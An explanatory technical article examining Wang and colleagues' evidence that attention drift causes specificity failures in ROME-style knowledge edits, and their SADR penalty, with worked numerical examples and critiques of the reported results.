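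To separate the routes, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which one runs the model once to collect its attention weights, then again with those weights frozen. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea across two models by patching the unedited model's attention weights into the edited model, which keeps its edited values. This removes the drift in the patched layers, so any remaining error must come from another source, such as the value route.

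They also tried to separate the routes while computing the target vector. In this variant of ROME, they stop gradients from passing through the attention weights, so the optimizer can improve the prediction only through the content that the heads carry. Optimization then no longer pushes the vector to attract attention, but the attention weights can still change, because the vector passes through $W_K$ in every later head and may alter the attention keys as a side effect.

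### One head, worked through

Some invented numbers show how much each route can matter. One head compares the final token's query with three tokens, the subject's last token and two others, and the scores are 1, 2 and 2. The subject's weight is

$$A(s) = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{2}+e^{2}} = \frac{2.72}{17.50} \approx 0.155,$$

and the other two tokens get 0.422 each. The edit raises the subject's score to 4 and leaves the other scores alone:

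$$\hat A(s) = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{2}+e^{2}} = \frac{54.60}{69.38} \approx 0.787.$$

The other tokens are now down to 0.107 each. The drift on the subject is 0.632, which is both the largest rise and the summed rise, since there is only one head. The KL divergence is

$$0.155\,\ln\frac{0.155}{0.787} \;+\; 2\times 0.422\,\ln\frac{0.422}{0.107} \;\approx\; -0.25 + 1.16 \;=\; 0.91 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The subject's own term is negative. All of the positive part comes from the tokens that lost attention, so in this direction the divergence mostly registers what the head has stopped reading. If an edit did the reverse and lowered the subject's score from 4 to 1, the divergence would be 0.98, slightly more, even though attention to the subject had collapsed.

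Now add content. Before the edit, suppose the value at "Tower" adds nothing to the score of "New York". Afterwards it adds 5 per unit of attention. The head's push toward "New York" is the weight times this amount:

| | Old value (0 per unit) | Edited value (5 per unit) |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight (0.155) | 0 | 0.78 |
| Edited weight (0.787) | 0 | 3.93 |

With both changes in place, the push is 3.93. Restoring the old attention weights cuts it by about 80 percent, to 0.78. Because the model exponentiates its scores, a push of 3.93 multiplies the odds of "New York" against any word the head doesn't affect by about 51, while a push of 0.78 multiplies them by about 2.2.

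Restoring the original attention removes 80 percent of the push, and restoring the old value while keeping the drift removes all of it. These shares add up to 180 percent because the attention weight and the value's content multiply each other, so the push can't be divided into 80 percent from drift and 20 percent from the edited value. A patching experiment that restores attention measures how much of an error depends on drift, given the edited values, but it can't show that those values are harmless.

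Drift also takes attention away from tokens that support the right answer. Suppose one of the other two tokens adds 5 to the correct answer's score per unit of attention, as "Museum" in "The Louvre Museum is located in" might do for "Paris". The edit reduces that token's contribution from 2.11 to 0.53, and the head then adds 3.40 more to the score of "New York" than to that of the correct answer. Restoring the old attention weights while keeping the edited value makes the head add 1.33 more to the correct answer's score instead, although this removes only part of the head's contribution to "New York".

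### Attention weights and attention contributions

The entries in the table are attention contributions, the amounts by which attention raises the score of a particular word. For one head and one token $j$, the contribution to word $w$ is

$$A(j)\; u_w^{\top} W_O v_j ,$$

where $u_w$ is the vector the model uses to score $w$, and normalization is again left out. The attention weight is one factor. A contribution can rise because the weight rises, because the content changes, or both.

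Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that a token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little to a head's output. They rewrote the output as a sum of transformed vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, and measured the length of each product in BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions. On 992 Wikipedia passages, many heads gave large weights to the token that separates two paragraphs, but the vectors multiplied by those weights were short, so the token added little. Across its occurrences, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning that larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. Drift toward or away from such a token would change the KL measure but barely affect the answer.

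The same problem exists in GPT-2. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that tokens with low attention there can have much longer value vectors. In its example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much to the sum as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. Accounting for length is only a partial correction, because a long vector may point in a direction unrelated to "New York". This is why the formula above multiplies by $u_w$.

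In the worked example, contributions can rise without drift. With the old attention weights, the edited value raises the contribution to "New York" from 0 to 0.78. If the edited value added about 25 per unit of attention instead of 5, the old weight of 0.155 would produce a contribution of 3.93, the same as the original edit produces with drift. Someone who recorded only contributions couldn't tell these two cases apart. Drift can also occur without a rise in the contribution to "New York". With the edited weight and the old value, the table shows a drift of 0.632 and a contribution of zero. Such a head would only amplify what "Tower" already carried, most likely "Paris".

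The terms used in the literature don't reliably distinguish these quantities. *One Mask to Rule Them All* argues that "overattention" makes edits succeed, but it measures how much attention layers contribute to a word's score. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) also measures contributions, but describes them as such. For each layer, it calculates how much the attention output changes a word's log-probability, then subtracts the unedited model's figure from the edited model's. The CoRE paper's "Average Contribution Score", despite its name, uses only attention weights.

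The contribution measured for a whole attention layer is a sum over every head and every token the heads attend to, so it can't show which token caused a rise. The rise could come from "Tower", or from a later token that picked up edited content from "Tower" in a lower layer. To attribute it to drift on the subject, a researcher would need the attention weights on the subject's last token from both models, on the same prompt.

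## The evidence that drift causes the failure

Wang and colleagues collected these weights for ROME edits to GPT-J. Their case that drift causes specificity failure has three premises: the damage passes through the attention layers, the model assigns the new object a higher probability on prompts with more drift, and reversing the drift removes the error. Only the experiment behind the third premise changes the attention weights directly, so the causal claim depends mostly on that experiment.

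### Copying edited outputs into the unedited model

Wang and colleagues used a form of patching they call contaminating substitution to find how the damage spreads through the model. They put outputs from the edited model into the unedited one and measured the resulting harm. This is the reverse of causal tracing, which repairs a corrupted run with vectors from a clean one.

Take the prompt "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". The researchers first ran the edited model on it and stored the output of every attention layer and MLP at every token. They then ran the unedited model on the same prompt, overwrote its outputs at one token position with the stored ones, and let it compute everything else as usual. They did this for six consecutive layers at a time and repeated it across all layers and positions. If $m$ stands for the original outputs and $\hat m$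 for the edited ones, the effect on a prompt $c$ is

$$\text{effect} = P_{m := \hat m}(o_{\text{true}} \mid c) - P(o_{\text{true}} \mid c),$$

where both probabilities come from the unedited model. A large negative effect means that these few outputs are enough to produce much of the damage.

Across 100 Distract Neighborhood prompts, the whole edit lowered the true object's probability by an average of 5.26 percentage points. Copying MLP outputs lowered it by up to 4.59 points, with strong effects near layer 5, the edited layer. Copying attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74 points, and this drop appeared at the final token in the middle and upper layers, where GPT-J normally extracts attributes from a subject.

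The two drops add up to 8.33 points, more than the whole edit causes, because they measure much of the same damage at two stages of one process. When the edited MLP output at "Tower" is copied into the unedited model, later attention heads read it and produce different outputs at the final token. Copying the edited attention outputs into the final token inserts that difference directly. The drops are therefore not separate shares of a total, and comparing them can't show that MLPs contribute slightly more to the failure than attention does.

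The MLP result is also nearly true by construction. ROME changes a single MLP, so copying that layer's output at every token would turn the unedited model into the edited one. Copying it at "Tower" alone should do nearly as much, and it reproduces 4.59 of the 5.26 points, or 87%. The attention result follows partly from the architecture, since only attention can carry information from "Tower" to the final token. The experiment adds the finding that six attention layers at one token reproduce 71% of the damage.

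Wang and colleagues repeated the attention test with windows of three and ten layers. The damage appeared in similar places each time, and wider windows reproduced more of it. With ten layers, it reached about 5 points, nearly the effect of the whole edit. They infer that contaminated information accumulates at the final token over many layers. However, wide windows locate the damage less precisely. *But is it really in Rome*, an examination of ROME, notes the same limit in causal tracing, where restoring ten layers at a time doesn't identify any single layer as holding the fact.

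Copying outputs between models can also have effects unrelated to the edit. When Wang and colleagues copied edited outputs into the last few layers, the true object became more probable. The color scale of their MLP map extends to a rise of 12.5 points, more than twice the loss from the edit itself. Lv and others had described a mechanism in the final layers that reduces overconfidence in predictions, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the substitution disrupts it. A model that runs partly on another model's outputs can enter states that neither would reach alone, so small differences between effects are weak evidence.

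### A weaker result on the Relation task

Wang and colleagues describe the findings on the Relation task as consistent with those above. The regions of the network are indeed similar, but the sizes are not. The maps for the new object's probability show this most clearly:

| Probability measured | Six layers of MLP outputs | Six layers of attention outputs | Whole edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object, Distract Neighborhood | −4.59 | −3.74 | −5.26 |
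| New object, Distract Neighborhood | about +20 | about +8 | about +20 |
| New object, Relation | about +35 | about +3 | about +35 |

(The rounded values, in percentage points, are the approximate limits of the maps' color scales. The estimate for the whole edit comes from copying entire token vectors, which at the final token of the last layer reproduces the edited model's answer.)

On Relation prompts, the edited attention outputs of any six layers produce less than a tenth of the rise in the new object's probability. The damage must still pass through attention on prompts such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is", because the edited content has no other way to get from "Tower" to the final token. The small effect seems to contradict this, so it must result from how the experiment measures the damage.

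One reason is that the transfer may be spread over more than six layers. Another is that probabilities don't change in proportion to the scores behind them. Suppose the unedited model gives "New York" a probability of 0.1% on a Relation prompt and the edited model gives it 48.4%, the average under ROME. The edit has then multiplied the odds of "New York" by about 940, which raises the natural logarithm of the odds by 6.84. If the copied attention outputs supply half of that 6.84, they multiply the odds by about 31, and the probability rises only to 3%, about 6% of the increase the full edit produces.

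By the same arithmetic, removing half of the push from the edited model also leads to 3%, but this is a 94% fall in probability. A partial cause therefore looks small when an experiment adds contamination to a healthy model and large when it removes contamination from a damaged one. The example uses an invented starting probability and treats an average as if it were one prompt, but the asymmetry appears whenever a word goes from very improbable to fairly probable. It also affects the restoration experiment, which starts from the damaged model and so favors drift.

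The substitution results do not establish whether attention drift causes the failure. Copying an attention output transfers the effects of both the attention weights and the edited content, so the experiment would give the same result if the edited model attended to "Tower" exactly as before and only the content at that token had changed to "New York".

### How closely drift tracks the error

For each prompt, Wang and colleagues calculated how far the attention weights drifted in the layers where attention outputs had affected the answer, which were layers 16 to 22 for the Distract Neighborhood task and 14 to 23 for the Relation task. They then correlated this drift with the probability that the edited model gave the new object. They also correlated that probability with three simpler properties of the edit, calculated from the hidden vectors before and after it.

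| Quantity | Distract Neighborhood | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of attention weights | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Largest rise in any head on the subject's last token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Summed rise over all heads on the subject's last token | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Largest change on all other tokens | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Length of the hidden vector after the edit | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Distance between the old and new hidden vectors | 0.01 | 0.31 |
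| Cosine similarity of the old and new hidden vectors | 0.02 | −0.15 |

Edits that shift attention more tend to produce more of the error. All the drift correlations are positive, and with p-values below 0.00001, they are unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the squared correlations show that a straight-line relationship with drift accounts for at most 30% of the variance on the Distract Neighborhood task and 38% on the Relation task. Some of the unexplained variance may come from the measure. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so if many prompts are near those limits, even a tight relationship would deviate from a straight line. The rest could reflect the content that heads carry, the strength of the correct answer in the original model, or drift in heads that don't influence the answer.

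Wang and colleagues argue from the table that attention to the subject's last token matters more than attention to other tokens, because 0.55 exceeds 0.49 and 0.53 exceeds 0.42. They also argue that a few heads with large drift matter more than many heads with small drift, because 0.55 exceeds 0.43 and 0.53 exceeds 0.50.

These numbers support both conclusions only weakly, though both may be right. The first comparison uses two measures that, as noted earlier, aren't independent. In the second, the difference on the Relation task is only 0.03. If the correlation of 0.53 came from 100 prompts, as the tracing maps did, its 95% interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.66. The broad KL measure also does better on the Relation task than either measure that singles out the subject.

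The last three rows test a rival explanation. Earlier work had linked the length and direction of the edit vector to the loss of general knowledge, and a very large edit might cause both more drift and more errors without the drift doing any harm. On the Distract Neighborhood task, length and distance are almost uncorrelated with the error, so they can't explain its linear correlation with drift. On the Relation task, the correlation of 0.31 shows that larger edits do go with more errors. Still, it is too weak to account for the 0.62. From these two values one can work out the lowest possible correlation between drift and error once length is held constant:

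$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62^2 - 0.31^2}{1 - 0.31^2}} \approx 0.56 .$$

This bound holds whatever the correlation between length and drift, which the table doesn't include. It does assume that the relationships are linear.

A more serious rival explanation is the amount of "New York" content in the edited vector. Cosine similarity measures how far the vector has turned from its old direction, but not whether it has turned toward a direction that attention heads translate into "New York". An edit that encodes the new object very strongly might also attract a lot of attention. Drift would then correlate with the error even if the content caused most of the error. Wang and colleagues don't report a correlation for the amount of this content.

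How hard a fact is to change could also cause both the drift and the failure. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 XL, drift under ordinary ROME correlated at 0.75 with how hard the fact was to install when gradients through the attention weights were blocked. Perhaps facts that are harder to change need stronger edits, which then change both attention and content.

Drift in the upper layers could also be partly a result of edited content that lower layers have already moved to the final token. Correlations can't distinguish this from drift that starts the error, so the third experiment is needed.

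### Restoring the old attention weights

Wang and colleagues ran the unedited model on the specificity prompts and stored its attention weights. They then ran the edited model on the same prompts, replacing its attention weights with the stored ones in ten consecutive layers. They left the edited content at "Tower" in place.

Patching the middle and upper layers worked best. The new object's probability fell by 54.0% on one task and 89.6% on the other, while the true object's rose by 28.6% and 739.2%. The sentence reporting these results doesn't specify which task comes first, but readers can work out the order from the average probabilities in the paper's main results.

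If the first figure in each pair belonged to the Relation task, the 739.2% rise would apply to the Distract Neighborhood task, where the edited model gives the true object 10.5% on average. The patch would have raised that to 88%, although the unedited model reaches only 13.8%. The opposite assignment is much more plausible:

| Task and answer | Edited model | Reported change | Implied after patching | Unedited model |
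|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distract Neighborhood, true object | 10.5% | +28.6% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
| Distract Neighborhood, new object | 24.9% | −54.0% | 11.5% | not given |
| Relation, true object | 3.3% | +739.2% | 27.6% | 8.8% |
| Relation, new object | 48.4% | −89.6% | 5.0% | not given |

On the Distract Neighborhood task, restoring the attention weights brings the true object almost back to its original probability and leaves it slightly more probable, on average, than the new object. The new object still has a probability of 11.5%, but the edit causes only part of this, because the prompt contains "New York" and the unedited model sometimes repeats it. If the unedited model gives the new object about 5%, the patch removes roughly two-thirds of the increase caused by the edit.

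The proposed mechanism would not produce the 739.2% figure. The figure implies that an edited model with its old attention restored gives the true object a probability of 27.6% on Relation prompts, three times as much as an unedited model does.

### Restoring one score at a time

A finer version of the experiment helps explain the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues restored only the final token's score for one earlier token, before the softmax, instead of replacing all the attention weights in a layer. They again patched ten layers at a time. Because the softmax still runs afterwards, lowering the subject's score automatically returns attention to the other tokens.

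Restoring the score for the subject's last token helped most, again in the middle and upper layers. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting changes in probability closely match those from replacing all the weights. This match is much better evidence for the role of the edited subject than the correlations are. If drift among the other tokens mattered independently, restoring one score should have recovered much less.

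The color scales of the Wang and colleagues maps allow a rough check. On the Distract Neighborhood task, restoring the subject's score raises the true object's probability by about 3 points and lowers the new object's by about 15, close to the 3.0 and 13.4 points implied by the full patch. On the Relation task, the map shows the new object's probability falling by up to about 30 points, compared with an implied 43. This larger gap would make sense if the edit had raised that probability by only about 35 points in the sample used for the map, as it did in the tracing experiment.

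For the true object on the Relation task, the largest rise on the map is only about 0.4 points, whereas the table above implies 24. The two results can agree if the edited model started at about 0.05%, since a gain of 0.4 points would then be a 739.2% increase. Such a low starting value is plausible because the whole edit lowered the true object's probability by less than 1 point on the Relation prompts in the tracing experiment, compared with 5.5 points on the full test set. The 739.2% figure might also be an average of percentage changes on individual prompts, which a few tiny starting values could dominate. Either way, it shouldn't be read as an eightfold recovery from the reported average of 3.3%.

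The large fall in "New York" on the Relation task is still believable, but the patch may barely raise the probability of the correct color. If the new object loses 30 points and the true object gains less than half a point, nearly all of the freed probability goes to other words. Some of those words may be acceptable continuations, but the evidence that the patch recovers the right answer, rather than only removing a wrong one, comes mainly from the Distract Neighborhood task.

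### Drift as a partial cause

Unlike the correlations, the patches justify a causal claim. With the edited MLP and the prompt held fixed, changing how much the final token attends to "Tower" has a large effect on the answer. Drift is therefore a substantial cause of the error for ROME on GPT-J, mostly through attention to the subject's last token.

On the Relation task, the fall in probability from 48.4% to 5.0% is a reduction of 89.6%, but it removes only 42% of the push in log-odds if the unedited model gives the new object 0.1%, as assumed earlier, or 63% if it gives 1%. The 89.6% therefore can't be taken as the share of the failure that drift causes. On the Distract Neighborhood task, assuming a starting probability of 5%, the 54.0% fall corresponds to about 51% of the push. These figures are rough because they rely on averages and assumed starting points, but they suggest that drift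 may be about equally important on the two tasks, despite the very different percentages.

The remaining error includes any that comes through the value route, which the patch doesn't block. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. Restoring attention can't bring that knowledge back. If the edited vector no longer holds the tower's color, a head with normal attention can't extract it. Attention layers outside the ten-layer window may also contribute to the remaining error.

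The published patches restore only the attention weights. A patch that kept the drifted weights but restored the original values at "Tower" would help to separate these possibilities. Comparing it with restoring the weights alone and with restoring both would show whether drift does any harm when the values at "Tower" are normal, for example by taking attention away from "Louvre Museum". The shares would probably still add up to more than 100%, as in the earlier worked example.

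All three tests also use a single editor on a single model, with one edit at a time. The failure appears in larger models, in Llama models and under very different editors, but similar scores don't show that the same heads, or even the same mechanism, cause it there. Drift could account for a different share of the failure in models that store more of their factual associations in attention.

The patches also don't show whether the drift is avoidable, because Wang and colleagues restored the old attention weights on the specificity prompts but not on the editing prompt, "Eiffel Tower is located in". If the same patch on the editing prompt also removed "New York", the edit would depend on the extra attention that makes the other answers wrong. An editing method then couldn't remove the drift afterwards without losing the edit, and would have to find a target vector that installs the new fact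 with less drift.

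## Restricting the drift during editing

ROME's loss has no term for attention, so it does not penalize a target vector that draws excess attention to the subject. Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), proposed by Wang and colleagues, adds this penalty while the editor optimizes the target vector. The rest of the editor stays the same, including the choice of layers, the key and the formula for the weight update, so SADR works with ROME, MEMIT and PMET. SADR acts only during editing, and the edited model then runs normally. The patching experiment, by contrast, had to overwrite attention weights every time the edited model read a prompt.

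### How the penalty works

SADR uses the same prompts $S_1, \dots, S_N$ that ROME optimizes on. Each one is the editing prompt "Eiffel Tower is located in" with a different random prefix.

1. Run the unedited model on each $S_j$ and store the attention weights $A_{\ell,h}$ that the final token gives to all tokens, for every head $h$ in every layer $\ell$.
2. For each layer and prompt, find the highest weight that any head gives to the subject's last token $s$. This is the cap, $M_\ell(S_j) = \max_h A_{\ell,h}(s)$.
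3. Put the trial vector $z$ in place of the MLP's output at "Tower", run the model again, and record the new weights $A^{z}_{\ell,h}$.
4. Select the heads whose new weight on $s$ exceeds the cap for their layer.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the old and new weights of each selected head, add the results to the loss, adjust $z$ by one gradient step, and return to step 3.

In symbols, the selected heads are

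$$H_\ell(S_j) = \{\,h : A^{z}_{\ell,h}(s) > M_\ell(S_j)\,\},$$

and the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SADR}}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h \in H_\ell(S_j)}\sum_{i} A_{\ell,h}(i)\,\log\frac{A_{\ell,h}(i)}{A^{z}_{\ell,h}(i)},$$

where $i$ runs over the tokens of $S_j$ and all attention weights are those for that prompt. The target vector then minimizes the old loss and the penalty together:

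$$v^* = \arg\min_z \big(\mathcal{L}(z) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SADR}}(z)\big).$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Step 4 runs again after every adjustment, so the selected heads change during the optimization.

Suppose a layer has four heads, whose weights on "Tower" in the unedited model are 0.10, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.20. The cap is 0.35. A trial vector changes the weights as follows:

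| Head | Unedited model | With trial vector | Above 0.35? | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | no | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.60 | yes | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | yes | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | no | 0.01 |

The divergences are calculated as if the other tokens keep their relative shares of the remaining attention. SADR penalizes heads 2 and 3, for a total of 0.46. It does not penalize head 1, although that head's weight on the tower tripled and its divergence is nearly as large as head 2's.

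The selection rule therefore depends on a head's attention weight on the subject, not on how far that weight has drifted. Any head may attend to "Tower" as strongly as the strongest head in its layer did before the edit without penalty. Above that cap, the penalty pulls the head toward its own original weights. Head 3, whose original weight was 0.05, would incur a penalty of 0.28 nats at a weight of 0.36 but none at 0.35.

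The penalty is small compared with the loss at the start of the optimization. For ROME on GPT-J, Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.01, so the layer in the example would add only 0.0046. When the model gives "New York" a probability of 50%, the main term of ROME's loss is 0.69, and the penalty hardly matters. At 99%, the main term is 0.010, and if twenty layers each added 0.0046, the penalty would be about nine times as large. By this arithmetic, SADR mostly affects the choice among vectors that already install the new fact, which may be why it reduces performance on the editing prompt itself so little.

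### One prompt penalized, other prompts protected

SADR computes its penalty only on the editing prompt. It never runs "The color of Eiffel Tower is" or any prompt about the Louvre during optimization, so it doesn't directly measure the answers it is meant to protect.

The penalty can still help on those prompts, because the edited MLP writes nearly the same vector at "Tower" in all of them, and later heads compute their attention keys from that vector. If the optimizer finds a vector whose keys match the final token's queries less strongly on a location question, they may also match less strongly on other questions. But this depends on how similar the queries are. A head that reads colors might attend little to the tower on the editing prompt, stay below the cap throughout the optimization, and then attend to the tower far too strongly when the question is about color.

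This is a reason to expect SADR to help more on the Distract Neighborhood task than on the Relation task. A Relation prompt asks about something other than the edited relation, but a distracting prompt ends with the same kind of question ("The Louvre Museum is located in") as the editing prompt, so the queries at its final token should be fairly similar to those SADR has constrained.

Even on the editing prompt, "Tower" can still gain influence over the final token in two other ways. The penalty covers only attention from the final token, so an intermediate token such as "located" can attend more to "Tower" and pass the information on to the final token. The penalty also doesn't limit the content that a head carries from "Tower", so an optimizer that can't raise the attention weight may strengthen that content instead.

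In the earlier invented example, the head pushed "New York" up by 3.93, with an attention weight of 0.787 and a content of 5 per unit of attention. If SADR held the weight at 0.35, the optimizer would have to raise the content to about 11.2 to get the same push. On an unrelated prompt where the head gives "Tower" only its old weight of 0.155, the push would then be 1.74, compared with 0.78 if the content had stayed at 5. That is still well below 3.93, so restricting the drift helps on prompts where ordinary ROME causes drift but could slightly harm those where it doesn't.

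It is unclear how much of this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues judge SADR by the edited models' answers, and they don't report how much drift remains after a SADR edit or what the new vectors contain. The better scores are consistent with the penalty reducing drift on the test prompts, but they don't measure that reduction.

### Results on five models

Wang and colleagues tested SADR on the same 1,683 facts, again one edit at a time. With ROME, SADR improved both specificity scores on all five models. In the table, "recovered" is the gain from SADR divided by the drop that ordinary ROME causes.

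| Model | Relation, ROME → with SADR | Recovered | Distract Neighborhood, ROME → with SADR | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 19.3 → 29.9 | 16% | 47.1 → 50.5 | 39% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 11.9 → 27.8 | 23% | 30.4 → 49.4 | 60% |
| Llama3-8B | 29.4 → 47.7 | 29% | 52.2 → 58.5 | 52% |
| Llama2-13B | 34.9 → 56.3 | 36% | 55.7 → 59.5 | 55% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 15.1 → 34.9 | 29% | 8.8 → 35.0 | 53% |

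On every model, SADR recovers a larger share of the loss on the Distract Neighborhood task than on the Relation task. This fits the difference in queries, but there could be other explanations, such as the edit erasing some knowledge about the subject. No restriction on attention can recover erased knowledge, so this would limit recovery on the Relation task in particular.

The average probabilities on GPT-J show a similar pattern. On Distract Neighborhood prompts, SADR raises the true object's probability from 10.5% to 14.2%, slightly above the unedited model's 13.8%. Yet the score on these prompts is still about 13 points below the unedited model's, so the new object must remain too probable on many of them. On Relation prompts, SADR raises the true object's probability only from 3.3% to 5.9%, compared with 8.8% before the edit.

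Results for the other two editors vary more. SADR did best with MEMIT on Llama2-13B, where the Relation Score rose from 15.9 to 48.2 and the Distract Neighborhood Score from 35.8 to 55.4. These gains recover 41% and 73% of the losses. SADR did worst on distracting prompts with GPT-NeoX-20B, where the score rose only from 16.2 to 18.5 for MEMIT and from 7.4 to 11.6 for PMET, compared with 58.3 for the unedited model. For PMET on that model, Wang and colleagues used a $\gamma$ of 0.002, the weakest penalty among their main settings, which may partly explain the small gain.

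Their headline figures are improvements of up to 130.9% and 295.8% on the two tasks, with a decrease of only 0.19% in edit success. All three match the results for ROME on GPT-NeoX-20B, where the Distract Neighborhood Score starts at 8.8. The score nearly quadruples, but the edited model still gives the new object a higher probability than the true one on about 65% of the prompts.

SADR also works on other data. On the full CounterFact dataset, GPT-J's Distract Neighborhood Score rises from 29.4 to 48.6, almost the same gain as in the main test. On the zsRE questions and recent Wikipedia facts, the Relation Score rises from 18.8 to 34.6 and the Distract Neighborhood Score from 31.8 to 36.8, just above the unedited model's 35.4.

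SADR's effects on more general measures are uneven. When the edited sentence preceded questions from PIQA, the test of everyday physics, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.8% after a ROME edit and 75.9% with SADR, close to the unedited model's 76.5%. The edit barely lowered GPT-J's score on that test, so SADR had little to restore. SADR reduced GPT-J's average perplexity after a ROME edit only from 68 to 64, so most of the damage to its modeling of ordinary text must come from something the penalty doesn't control.

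### WISE and MEND

The same idea can be applied to editors that have no target vector. Wang and colleagues added a loss on attention drift to the training of WISE's separate memory and of the network with which MEND computes its weight updates. On GPT-J, the results were:

| Editor | Efficacy | Neighborhood | Relation | Distract Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 100.0 | 67.1 | 25.2 | 5.9 |
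| WISE with SADR | 100.0 | 71.2 | 36.4 | 12.7 |
| MEND | 98.7 | 11.8 | 24.5 | 5.4 |
| MEND with SADR | 95.6 | 11.9 | 39.7 | 7.4 |

The gains on the Relation task are similar in size to those with ROME, which suggests that excess attention contributes to the failure in these editors too. On distracting prompts, both editors still score far below the unedited model's 62.0. MEND's Neighborhood Score doesn't change, since limiting attention to the edited subject has little effect on prompts that don't mention it.

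### Human judgments and generated text

Scores that compare two probabilities can miss errors in running text, so Wang and colleagues also asked people to compare outputs. For each of the three editors, nine annotators read pairs of continuations, one from a model edited with SADR and one from a model edited without it. For specificity, edit success and fluency, they chose the better text or declared a tie. The pairs came from GPT-J and Llama3-8B, 20 from each.

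| SADR compared with | Specificity: win / loss | Edit success: win / loss | Fluency: win / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 28.3% / 17.5% | 25.8% / 19.7% | 51.7% / 32.8% |
| MEMIT | 37.2% / 24.7% | 21.9% / 12.2% | 47.8% / 35.3% |
| PMET | 37.8% / 31.7% | 35.3% / 39.2% | 50.3% / 27.8% |

Annotators preferred SADR more often than the plain editor in eight of the nine comparisons. Its advantage is clearest in fluency, not specificity. Each row is based on 40 pairs of texts, and because the annotators largely agreed, nine opinions on one pair provide much less evidence than nine independent observations. On specificity against ROME, the percentages amount to about 11 wins and 7 losses out of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

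This evaluation is also limited because its prompts contained the edited subject and relation, and so called for the new fact. Annotators could notice whether the rest of the text went wrong, but they did not judge answers to unrelated questions about the subject, where the scores show the most damage.

Individual outputs show that SADR can reduce a side effect without removing it. In one example, the edit moved the origin of the show Akademi Fantasia to France. GPT-J edited with ordinary ROME then continued "Maria Mariana II, formulated in" with "the French Academy". With SADR, the model continued with "1852", a sensible kind of answer, but it then called Maria Mariana II the most famous of the country's academicians and described a French academy of fine arts. In another example, the edit changed the language of the designer Irma Boom from Dutch to French, but neither edited model correctly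 gave French as her mother tongue when prompted. The model edited with ROME wrote "English", while the one edited with SADR wrote "Spanish" and called French her "father tongue".

### Weaker answers to reworded prompts

SADR barely reduces the edit's success on the editing prompt. For ROME on GPT-J, the Efficacy Score falls from 99.9 to 99.8, and the average probability of the new object from 99.4% to 99.3%. The drop is larger on reworded prompts such as "Eiffel Tower stands in", where the Paraphrase Score falls from 99.6 to 96.4 and the average probability of the new object from 76.9% to 53.7%.

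The Paraphrase Score understates this loss because it only requires the new object to be more probable than the true one. An answer can lose a third of its probability and still pass. The score is also near the top of its scale, so even a small drop means a large relative increase in failed edits, from about 1 in 240 reworded prompts to 1 in 27.

Other models show the same pattern. With ROME, the average probability on reworded prompts drops from 64.1% to 47.0% on Llama3-8B and from 74.7% to 59.1% on GPT-NeoX-20B. With PMET on GPT-J, it drops from 54.8% to 34.9%, and the probability on the editing prompt also drops, from 91.0% to 81.4%. Wang and colleagues report a decrease of less than 3% on the editing and generalization tasks. This slightly understates the drop, as the Paraphrase Score falls by 3.2 points for ROME and 3.6 for PMET on GPT-J.

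Some of the probability that SADR removes on reworded prompts may have been excess, so the drop isn't necessarily a defect. GPT-J seldom gives true facts a high probability. On neighborhood prompts such as the one about the Louvre, the unedited model gives the correct answer an average probability of only 6.2%. After a SADR edit, it still gives the false location of the Eiffel Tower a far higher probability than it gives most of what it learned in training. But the 53.7% average could include wordings on which the new fact has almost disappeared, and the published averages don't show how the losses are distributed.

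Edited models reason from the new fact about as well with SADR as without it. On questions that require one step of reasoning from the edit, GPT-J scores 52.4 with ROME alone and 50.4 when SADR is added, compared with 33.1 for the unedited model. Across five models and three editors, the largest drop is 3.1 points, for ROME on Llama2-13B, and in several settings the score rises a little.

Wang and colleagues argue that 97% generalization with stable edits is often preferable to 100% with serious errors elsewhere. This seems right for most uses, since ordinary ROME gets nearly nine in ten Relation prompts wrong. Someone correcting a dangerous error might reasonably prefer 100% generalization, because users can phrase a question in many ways and a single failure could matter.

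SADR adds modest computing overhead. It has to store attention weights for a few short prompts, which take up almost no memory compared with GPT-J's six billion parameters. On an A100 graphics processor, SADR increased the time per edit for ROME on GPT-J from 7.80 to 9.65 seconds, or about 24%. It isn't clear that this comparison includes all the optimization steps SADR normally uses. SADR normally takes four times as many steps, which should take considerably longer, and elsewhere Wang and colleagues give 20 to 80 seconds as the typical time for an edit.

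### Restraining selected heads or all of them

A simpler method would penalize drift in every head. Wang and colleagues compared this with SADR for ROME on GPT-J, at several values of $\gamma$. Restraining only the selected heads gave higher edit success (the average of Efficacy and Paraphrase) and higher specificity (the average of the three specificity scores). They conclude that not all drift is harmful.

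This result makes sense on the editing prompt, where the model is supposed to read new information from "Tower" and some heads may need to attend to it more. In the example with four heads, a penalty on all of them would also restrain heads 1 and 4, whose attention to "Tower" stays within the layer's normal range. It is less clear why restraining more heads should also reduce specificity. Perhaps an optimizer that can't shift attention even moderately has to write a stronger vector, which does more damage on other prompts.

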